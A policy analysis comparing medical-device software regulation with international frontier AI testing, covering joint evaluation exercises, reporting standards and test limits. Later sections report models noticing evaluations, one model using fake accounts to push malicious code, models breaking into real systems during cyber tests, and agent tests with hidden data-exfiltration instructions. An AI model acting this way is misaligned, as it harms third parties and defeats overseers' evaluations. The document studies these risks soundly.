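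EU guidance from 2019 links the forum's categories to the EU's own classes. The program that distinguishes the two kinds of stroke belongs in class III, the highest of four, and the alert program in class IIb, one step lower. A notified body, a private organization designated by a government, must assess both products before sale.

The United States has no rule that assigns a device class based on a program's category. In February 2018 the FDA reviewed ContaCT, an alert program from Viz.ai, and put it in class II, the middle of three classes. Makers of similar programs can now get clearance by showing that theirs are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A program that diagnoses the type of stroke could also go into class II if the FDA decided that specific requirements, such as performance tests and warnings, were enough to control the risk. The EU starts with the worst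 harm a wrong answer could cause, so it puts the stroke-diagnosis program in its top class.

The forum had warned in 2014 that its table was not a regulatory classification. According to IMDRF (2026), the United States, Canada and Japan have not fully implemented the table, even though an FDA official led the group that wrote it. All three have implemented the definition. In *IMDRF Publishes Report on Implementation of IMDRF Guidance*, Pugh and Loh (2026) find that the most widely adopted document is a set of codes for reporting problems with devices, which every member except China and Russia uses in full. Sharing a vocabulary is easier for regulators because it doesn't affect their decisions.

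### Clinical evaluation in three steps

The forum agreed in 2017 on how a manufacturer should show that its software works, and the FDA issued the text as its own guidance. For the stroke alert program, the steps would be:

1. Valid clinical association. The maker shows, usually from published research, that the feature the program looks for in a scan really indicates a blocked artery.
2. Analytical validation. The maker shows that the program processes scans correctly and gives the same output each time it receives the same scan.
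3. Clinical validation. The maker shows that the output is accurate and useful for the intended patients in the intended setting.

For ContaCT, the company compared the program's results on 300 scans with two specialists' readings and presented evidence that the program could alert a stroke specialist sooner than usual practice did.

An accurate program can still fail in a hospital where doctors ignore its alerts or trust them too much. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft open for comment until July, therefore treats clinical evaluation as a test of the whole device together with its users and their routines. It also says regulators may sometimes apply results from one country's patients to another's if the patients, diseases and medical practice are similar. That could spare companies some repeated studies. But the draft creates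 no duty like the one in the OECD's rule for chemicals, and caution is reasonable because a different make of scanner or mix of patients can change how well the software performs.

### One audit for several regulators

The forum's most practical form of sharing is the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), which started as a pilot in 2014 and became fully operational in 2017. One audit checks a manufacturer's quality management against the rules of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The audit does not determine whether a particular device is safe.

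The five regulators jointly assess private auditing organizations. These organizations audit the manufacturers and send the reports to the regulators (IMDRF, 2026). Each manufacturer chooses and pays its auditor, as carmakers in Europe do with technical services, so the program depends heavily on how well the regulators supervise the auditors.

Each regulator still decides how much weight to give the audit report and whether to allow a device onto the market. Canada requires the audit for all but its lowest-risk class of devices, according to Chen (2026). The FDA accepts the audit in place of a routine inspection but can still send its own inspectors when it suspects a problem.

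The EU, the United Kingdom, Singapore and the World Health Organization are observers. They can raise concerns, but the five members make the final decisions (Bouchra (2026)). Eight affiliates, including Mexico, South Korea and South Africa, use the reports under their own rules. Malaysia, for example, has accepted the reports in applications for approval since September 2025 (MDA (2025)). The United Kingdom and South Korea have shown interest in full membership, according to MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026).

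Ramaley argues that combining five sets of rules in one audit multiplied its cost and complexity, and that smaller economies cannot afford to join. He wants regulators to rely instead on accredited certificates for ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in device companies, which they can check in a free database. That would be cheaper, but regulators would have less control over the auditors. His complaint about complexity may weaken with time, because a joint audit has less to add to ISO 13485 as the five sets of rules become more alike. In February 2026, the FDA replaced its own quality rules with a regulation that incorporates the standard (Chen (2026), in *MDSAP in 2026*).

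### Ten principles for machine learning

A machine learning program finds patterns in example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its maker can retrain it on new data, and the new version may do better on most patients and worse on some.

In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the British device regulator published ten principles for developing medical devices that use machine learning. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) adopted practically the same ten in January 2025, according to *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025). Extending a short, non-binding text from three regulators to the whole forum thus took more than three years.

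Several of the principles address known causes of misleadingly good test results. Under IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), the test data should be independent of the training data, because a program can score well on scans that are the same as, or very similar to, those it was trained on. Removing duplicates is not enough, because if both sets come from the same hospital, the program may have learned to recognize that hospital's scanner. The data should also represent the intended patients, and makers should test the doctor and the program together and monitor performance after sale.

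The principles include no minimum accuracy, sample size or test protocol. Two regulators could follow them and still disagree about whether 300 scans are enough. The forum acknowledges that generative AI makes performance harder to measure, and that a device may be built around a general-purpose model that the device maker does not control. The 2026 draft adds that a change to such a model can degrade the device.

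### Approving changes in advance

Normally, a company that makes a significant change to a device has to apply again. If the device is software that improves through retraining, the company must either apply often or leave the product outdated, and developers of frontier AI models release new versions even faster. Predetermined change control plans are meant to solve this problem by having the regulator approve a range of future changes, and the tests they must pass, together with the original device. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in December 2022, and the agency finalized its guidance for AI devices two years later.

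Suppose the maker of a stroke alert program wants to retrain it every year and extend it to a new brand of scanner.

1. The company describes the planned changes. They must keep the program within its intended use, so it could not add the detection of brain tumors.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, covering how it will collect data, retrain the program, test the result and release the update. The protocol might require the new version to find at least 90% of blockages in scans from hospitals that supplied no training data.
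3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. After approval, the company retrains and tests the program. If the new version passes, the company documents the result, informs users and releases it without a new application. If the version fails, the company may not release it under the plan.

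A version that finds 85% of blockages on average has about a one-in-ten chance of reaching 90% on a test that includes 100 blockages. A company that kept retraining and testing would eventually pass by luck, so a sound plan has to limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data.

The FDA authorized an early plan of this kind in February 2020, for Caption Guidance, software that helps nurses and others without special training take ultrasound images of the heart. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the plans have worked. The FDA's public database shows which devices have one, but companies do not have to publish the test results for each later change.

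An American plan does not bind other countries. The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint principles for such plans in 2023, according to AgencyIQ. The forum consulted on its own draft from October to December 2025 and received 143 comments from ten stakeholders (IMDRF (2026)). The forum's 2026 draft still describes the plans as a tool for regulators "within a specific jurisdiction". Until countries accept each other's plans, the plans may even lead to different versions being used in different countries, since a company can update its program in the United States while hospitals elsewhere wait for their regulator to approve the same change.

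Versions can also differ between hospitals. The 2026 draft allows for a maker to retrain a program on local data to suit one site. A foreign regulator that wanted to rely on the original test results would then have to ask which version produced them.

### How strong is the evidence behind approved devices?

A change control plan typically compares a new version with the version the regulator approved, so it cannot make up for weak evidence behind the original approval. Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices from 2015 to 2020. They reported in 2021 that 126 had undergone only retrospective studies, in which researchers run the software on data already collected. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, which follows the software in use on new patients. The summaries for 93 of the 130 devices reported no evaluation at more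 than one site.

In a later analysis of 521 devices, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them, or 43%. Only 22 had gone through a randomized trial.

These counts partly reflect what the FDA publishes, and its reviewers may have seen studies that the summaries leave out. A retrospective study can reasonably test whether a program reads scans correctly, but it is much weaker evidence that patients benefit, because that depends on what doctors do with the result. The lack of multi-site testing seems the more serious problem for international use. If nobody has checked whether a program works in a second American hospital, a regulator in another country has little reason to assume it will work in hospitals there.

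The gaps exist partly because most AI devices in the United States get clearance by being similar to an earlier device, which often requires no new clinical trial. The forum's three steps of clinical evaluation describe good evidence, but each regulator decides how much of it to require.

### Principles for AI in drug development

Drug regulators have started the same way. On 14 January 2026 the FDA and the EMA published ten joint principles on the use of AI to produce or analyze evidence about medicines, from laboratory studies to monitoring after sale. The work took two years, according to Sassmannshausen's *EU and US Regulators Reach Landmark Accord on AI Principles* (2026).

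EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) says a company should define what it uses an AI model for, document where the data came from, match the amount of testing to the risk, and re-evaluate the model periodically. If a company wanted to replace an animal study with a model that predicts liver damage, both agencies would expect it to validate the model for that purpose. But the principles do not specify which reference drugs to use or how many harmful ones the model may miss, so the agencies could reach different answers.

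ICH began in 1990 with tests that companies were already repeating for each region. With AI, the two agencies have agreed on principles before either has a settled test to harmonize, which could prevent some differences from arising. The European drug industry federation welcomed the principles but told Sassmannshausen that they do not fundamentally change how companies already use AI, and that the regulators still need to agree on terms and definitions.

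## International cooperation on frontier AI testing, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the regulators who wrote these principles for medical AI, most of the government institutes that test frontier AI models cannot keep a product off the market. The main exception is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Britain and the United States announced institutes in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and others followed. Leading developers have let the British institute test models before release, but only voluntarily, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

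The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator (Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*). China, which develops some of the best open models, is not a member.

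Sorted by what countries can share, the network's work and the political declarations of 2026 amount to the following.

| What countries can share | Frontier AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test method | A guide to automated tests, but no agreed test for any particular danger |
| Quality of the tester | Advice on planning and record-keeping, but no inspectors |
| Data | Results of joint exercises, and a promise to publish findings in a standard format |
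| Approval | Nothing |
| Rule for what is safe enough | Nothing |

### Three joint exercises

The network's first exercise came closest to a ring trial. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public question sets. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose easy tests, including grade-school math problems, because it wanted to learn how to test jointly rather than find out anything new about the model.

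Singapore measured a math score of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, even though the American and Singaporean teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text, and to limits on how long the model could reason. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British and American margins of error still did not overlap, so some difference between their methods probably remained.

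In a reading test, the teams wrote their own instructions to see how much the wording mattered. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 for the American team, 77.5 for Singapore's and 73.3 for Britain's. If a law had set a limit of 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the American test.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring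 its safeguards. People judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English.

A third model also graded the answers, and its verdicts differed from the human graders' in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. The automated grader often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The automated grader passed the answer because it included a warning, but the human grader failed it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

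Translating a test word for word does not make it the same test everywhere, because even the right answer can depend on the country. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute, which graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

This exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which Britain led. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the members saved time reviewing the results because they had agreed on instructions and software beforehand.

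The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests for outright fraud. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's private data to a stranger. Depending on the language, the better agent passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and the other passed 14% to 35%.

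These pass rates reflect more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, if it could not use the tools. When tested in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. With 156 tasks, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about eight points in either direction. Two automated graders disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, mostly because they were more lenient.

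In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on hacking puzzles. They ran a common baseline, then each changed different settings. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. Chance affected the results more than these changes did. For 45 of the 79 puzzles in one set, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so a tester who ran each puzzle once could easily have reached a different result.

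A setting called temperature controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues report that higher temperatures hurt the performance of Model E but not Model F. The UK AI Security Institute's online summary, *International joint testing exercise*, attributes the decline to Model F instead. One of the two must be wrong, but outsiders cannot repeat the test to find out which because the models are anonymous.

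The later exercises were larger than the first but less like ring trials. Singapore ran the main language tests itself, while most other countries translated prompts and graded answers. In the second exercise, only Japan and Australia repeated the language tests, in one language each. The exercises therefore provide good evidence of where graders disagree, but much less of whether two institutes would independently get the same result. They also had no minimum level of agreement, such as the 80% required of the Epi2SensA skin test.

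The United States played a smaller role after the pilot. It contributed analysis to the second exercise but is not listed as a participant in the third. The hacking tests did, however, use software that its institute had written.

### A guide to automated tests

The network finished its first best practice document in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. Like the OECD's laboratory principles, the document builds on an American text, a draft guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is written for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* covers automated tests, in which software grades the answers, and follows an evaluator's work in order:

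1. **Define the purpose.** The evaluator decides why it is testing the model and exactly what it wants to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions.
2. **Choose an existing test.** It checks that the test measures that ability, is neither too easy nor too hard, and has not leaked into the model's training data.
3. **Write the protocol.** This fixes the questions, the instructions to the model and the scoring.
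4. **Elicit the model's abilities.** The evaluator adjusts instructions and settings until the model performs at the level relevant to the purpose. It uses one set of questions for these adjustments and a separate set for the final score.
5. **Write the code.** Each version gets a number, so that anyone can trace a result to the version that produced it.
6. **Run the test.** The evaluator starts with small trial runs and keeps full records of what the model received and produced.
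7. **Look for errors.** It reads transcripts to see whether the model cheated, misunderstood the task or noticed that it was being tested.

The rule in step 4 would have prohibited the late change to the scoring rules in the Epi2SensA trial. The document suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and 20–30% for the final score. This works well for a test with thousands of questions, but one of the hacking tests in the third exercise has only 40 puzzles, which would leave 8 to 12 for the final score. A model that solved five out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The document calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more.

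Two institutes could follow the document and still get different results. Under its guidance, evaluators score all models in the same way but can vary the instructions when measuring the most a model can do. All three teams in the 2024 reading test could probably have justified their instructions under this rule, even though their scores were more than nine points apart. An OECD Test Guideline allows much less variation because it specifies the method itself. The network's document is more like Good Laboratory Practice, since it mainly covers planning and records, but no government inspects evaluators for compliance with it.

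The document's scope is also narrow. It does not explain how to build a new test or how to interpret the results. It leaves out agents, red-teaming (attempts to break a model's safeguards), expert assessment of specialized skills, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out human uplift studies, which measure whether people do a task better with a model than with other tools such as an internet search. Evaluators need several of these to judge whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, so the document covers the tests that are easiest to standardize rather than those that matter most for severe harm. That is a reasonable place to start, and the network plans to cover agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

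### Reporting the results

Institutes that use different tests could still make their reports easier to compare. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a reporting standard called STREAM after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It lists what a developer should disclose about how it ran the tests and how the results affected its decisions, and includes a three-page template.

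Canada's institute published broader guidance in 2026 as part of the network's series on evaluation. *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) asks evaluators to state the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. Uncertainty matters because a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly could have a true score between 74% and 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly is not clearly better.

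Neither text is yet a common dossier like the Common Technical Document, which regulators require drug companies to use and which gives every study a fixed place. The Canadian guidance lists subjects to cover and warns that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

Confidentiality is also harder to handle for AI than for drugs. A drug company can send its full trial reports to a regulator, and publishing them would not spoil the next trial. If an AI evaluator publishes its questions, developers may train later models on them, and a detailed account of a successful jailbreak shows readers how to repeat it. The Canadian guidance therefore recommends three levels of detail, one each for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. The institutes could then check each other's work even if outsiders could not, but only if they send each other the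 sensitive details.

### Who may test an unreleased model

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. According to Stan, an American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute.

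The administration reversed its position in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times about a Telegraph report. The Telegraph report is the only source for the reversal, since neither the White House nor the companies had responded to Reuters.

The American government had some reason for concern, since a model that is good at finding security flaws could be dangerous if it leaked, and a government may want to fix its own systems first. But the episode showed a weakness in relying on voluntary access. Most of the leading frontier AI developers are in one country, and a request from its government was enough to interrupt another government's testing. British chemical regulators had a similar problem when they lost access to the EU's data. A country in the 1958 vehicle agreement, by contrast, has little reason to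 stop its carmakers from having their cars tested abroad.

### Declarations without a duty to accept results

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They also asked governments to coordinate common standards, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. By the next day 21 countries had signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

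Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, China and Google did not. Only four of the network's ten members signed.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardized format and to create a public repository. The declaration goes further than the September call because it covers shared results as well as shared standards, and developers have signed it. But it sets no deadline, does not define "non-sensitive",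 and names nobody to check whether the signatories comply.

Neither declaration obliges a government to accept another's test results, nor does the network's guidance. The Paris text refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so a government could recognize foreign standards but does not have to. All three are weaker than the OECD's binding rule for chemical data, and even than the qualified duty in the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade.

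For now, the lack of a duty to accept foreign test results probably costs developers little. Mutual Acceptance of Data saves money because many governments demand the same studies before a chemical can go on sale. Where AI testing is voluntary, a developer can decline to repeat a test. The EU already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it is only one market. If each of the countries behind the September call required testing before release on its own terms, developers could face about twenty sets of tests. They would then have the same reason as chemical companies to want their results accepted abroad.

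### Proposals that borrow from older regimes

Researchers were proposing stronger arrangements before the network existed. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues argued that there were too few kinds of evaluators, that they divided the work badly, and that some had poor incentives. They proposed a consortium of developers and outside evaluators to coordinate tests and the response to dangerous results. Like the early ICH, it would include industry, gaining the developers' expertise but facing the same suspicion of capture. However, ICH also included regulators who could turn its guidelines into national requirements, and the consortium would need governments to do that.

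*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, proposed an international organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. It would set minimum standards for regulating AI and check whether each country's regulator enforced them. Participating countries would ban imports of goods that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialized chips.

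The proposal is modeled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering, but it also resembles the OECD's evaluations of national inspection programs for chemical laboratories. The penalty would be much heavier, though, because a country that failed the AI evaluation would lose trade, while one that fails the OECD's loses only the automatic acceptance of its studies abroad.

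The threat of a trade ban might persuade a small country to improve its oversight. It would be much less credible against the United States, because banning goods that depend on American AI would hurt the countries that imposed the ban. The proposal also requires more trust than the OECD system did at the start, because chemical regulators agreed on test methods years before they made inspections binding. An organization that certified AI regulators today would have to judge their work before the regulators had agreed on what a good test is.

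*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends common evaluation steps, which would be a more modest start. This is closer to how Mutual Acceptance of Data began, and it could start without American legislation if developers used the agreed steps voluntarily. But common steps alone would not stop a second government from asking for the test again. That government would also have to promise to accept the first result, and so far none of the network's documents contains such a promise.

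## Where frontier AI assessment differs from testing chemicals, drugs and cars

A government can sensibly accept a foreign test result if its own laboratory would probably have got a similar one. For chemicals, decades of shared methods and laboratory inspections make that a reasonable assumption. People who have compared frontier AI with chemicals, drugs and cars disagree about how far AI testing could follow the same approach.

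In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that AI is ready for approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests and can keep a product off the market based on the results. They argue that this works only if the regulator can identify the product, see whether the company ran the tests, and measure known harms with established methods. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly so far, although they think this could change. They also expect harmonization to matter more for AI than for medicines, because a model from a lightly regulated country could cause harm everywhere.

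*Frontier AI Auditing* is more optimistic about borrowing from mature industries. It recommends importing their practices quickly, and argues that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors and product testing laboratories under strict terms. The two positions are partly compatible, since an auditor can check a company's claims without the power to block a release. But both depend on tests whose results remain meaningful outside the test setting.

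### One model, several scores

Methylene chloride is the same substance in Tokyo and Berlin, but an AI model's name identifies what is being tested much less precisely. A model's test score depends on the exact version, whether the developer has switched the safeguards on, which tools and how much computing power the model can use, and elicitation, the work of drawing out its full capabilities.

In the international network's reading test, one model's score varied by more than nine points depending on the instructions. The computing budget can matter even more. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, found that models did up to 59% better in simulated network attacks when they could process 100 million tokens, or word fragments, instead of 10 million. But the international network saw almost no benefit from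 doubling the computing budget of two open models, so testers cannot assume the effect is the same for every model and task.

Developers do not always disclose such details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard under which developers would state the version, the active safeguards and the elicitation methods. OpenAI, for example, changed a published biology test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its o3 model. This made the test more realistic, but readers could no longer compare the score with earlier ones unless they knew exactly what had changed. Some developers report results only for models with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses them.

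In chemical testing, the animals and technicians differ between laboratories even when the substance is the same, so the contrast with AI is weaker than it first appears. In the bisphenol A dispute, for example, the untreated mice had unusually heavy prostates. Toxicologists reduce such differences by standardizing the strain, dose and procedure. Governments could likewise standardize a model's version, tools and computing budget.

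Standardizing the instructions and tools used in a test would make scores repeatable but might miss the danger. A government worried about cyberattacks wants to know how much a determined attacker could get out of a model, not how it performs with one standard set of instructions. Toxicologists address a similar problem by giving animals high doses. But they know how to raise a dose, whereas nobody knows in advance which instructions or tools will bring out a model's full ability.

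Companies that build products on a model can also retrain it or connect it to new software. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to say when a modified model counts as a new product and to combine reports of harm from different versions. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* argues for reliable tests of whole systems as well as models. Testing whole systems would be closer to how regulators treat complete cars, but there are far more AI products than frontier models to test.

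### Tests that a model can recognize

Unlike a laboratory rat in a pesticide approval study, a language model can pick up clues in the text that it is being tested, and it might behave differently as a result.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026 found models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

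It is much harder to establish that a model behaves better because it recognizes a test than to establish that it recognizes the test. During a cybersecurity test by the UK institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change. The scores would look the same under either explanation, so they cannot establish whether the newer models are safer or only better at taking tests.

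METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had a similar disagreement with Anthropic over an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's evidence about how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

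Volkswagen's defeat devices show that a product can detect a test without being intelligent. But engineers wrote that software deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the code. A model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anybody intending it, and nobody can yet reliably determine why by examining its internal workings. The AI equivalent of Europe's on-road emissions tests would be to observe models in real use, which requires records that only the developer or its customers hold.

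### Published questions and full marks

The OECD publishes its Test Guidelines so that any laboratory can follow them, and publishing a test does not change how a chemical performs on it. AI developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of published tests. A model trained on those answers can score well by reproducing them.

To measure the effect of contamination, Zhang and colleagues wrote roughly a thousand new questions in the style of a popular school math test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new questions, while many leading models lost little. Contamination can therefore distort a comparison between two models, but it does not explain most of what the best models can do.

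Saturation, when models score near the top of a test, is probably the bigger problem for safety. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, notes that its best task-based tests of automated research have saturated. Low scores on such tests used to be good evidence that a model could not do something dangerous. Developers lose that evidence when models score high, although a high score does not prove that a model can do the dangerous thing, because real work is harder than a test.

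Crash testers have both problems too, since carmakers design for the tests and most new cars earn five stars. But cars improve slowly enough for a new test to stay useful for years.

Keeping questions private is the obvious remedy for contamination. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of AI developers, customers and regulators with 13 benchmarks, or standard tests. Private questions narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. This result depends on how the simulation represents the market, so the paper presents it as a source of hypotheses rather than a prediction.

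Secrecy also makes it harder for a foreign government to accept a result, because it can't judge whether the questions measure the right thing without reading them. Chemical ring trials, which use public methods and coded samples, suggest a partial solution. Governments could publish how they write and score a test but share its questions only among their institutes. Those institutes would have to trust one another not to leak the questions.

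### Dangerous tests and secret results

In the test of Mythos 5, the UK institute asked the model to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

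Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during tests by an outside partner. The partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the real internet. A model's ability to recognize a test is no protection if someone tells it that real systems are part of a test.

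Drug testing has also injured people, as in 2006, when an antibody trial in London put six healthy volunteers in intensive care. But those men had agreed to take part, unlike the organizations that Claude broke into. Governments have a reason besides cost to share AI tests, because each unnecessary repeat risks another accident, much as each unnecessary chemical study uses more animals.

The results can be hazardous too. McCaslin and colleagues recommend omitting from the public report details that could help someone build a weapon, and giving them instead to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then adds a statement to the report. Readers have to trust that body, as they trust the inspectors who certify a chemical laboratory.

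Commercial secrets cause more familiar difficulties. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers cannot check how well the evidence supports those conclusions.

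Secrecy slowed cooperation in the older fields but did not stop it. A confidentiality arrangement like the one that let the FDA share its factory inspection reports with the EU might protect an AI developer's trade secrets. It would do less to address the national security concerns that prompted the White House's request to delay British testing.

### Fast models and slow methods

AI developers work on a much shorter cycle than the bodies that write international guidelines. Recent ICH guidelines took four to ten years, and a skin allergy test that reached the OECD's guidelines in two years was unusually quick. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6, and by August the company was assessing Mythos 5 and another model it identified only as Model 2. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is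 developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that parts of an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when those assumptions no longer hold. It would combine continuous checks on the model itself with periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions. Change control plans for medical software follow a similar idea.

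A test method can be older than the product it tests, however. Regulators have used the same headlamp Regulation for many generations of lamps. Governments need a new AI test only when models become too capable for the old one or learn to get around it, though this happens much sooner than with headlamps. They could also agree once on how to design, run and report a test, and then replace the questions as often as necessary.

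Carpenter and Ezell write that American drug regulation began in 1906 with the power to inspect drugs and remove them after sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until after 1962. Regulators had decades to learn, which AI regulators may not get. Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study written for Microsoft, argue that drug testing and the state's power to refuse a drug developed together. Companies pay for large trials because they cannot sell a new medicine without approval. If governments wait for mature AI tests before requiring any, they remove one of the main reasons for companies to develop them.

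Gradual learning also depends on society being able to recover from its mistakes. Several of the main drug laws were passed after disasters, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks may leave conditions that are hard to escape. They see this as a possible reason for stricter rules from the start, even though the tests are immature.

### Predicting a harm that has not happened

Drug regulators know that medicines can damage the liver and how to detect the damage with a blood test. Trials include enough patients for common side effects to appear. Carpenter and Ezell see no well-established warning signs of this kind for AI catastrophes, and they consider this perhaps the most important obstacle to approval regulation.

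Ruling out rare harms also requires a very large number of tests. If a model completes 43 runs without causing harm, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harm is below about 7% of runs. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without harm. Even then, the conclusion would apply to real use only if the test resembled it and the model behaved the same way outside the test.

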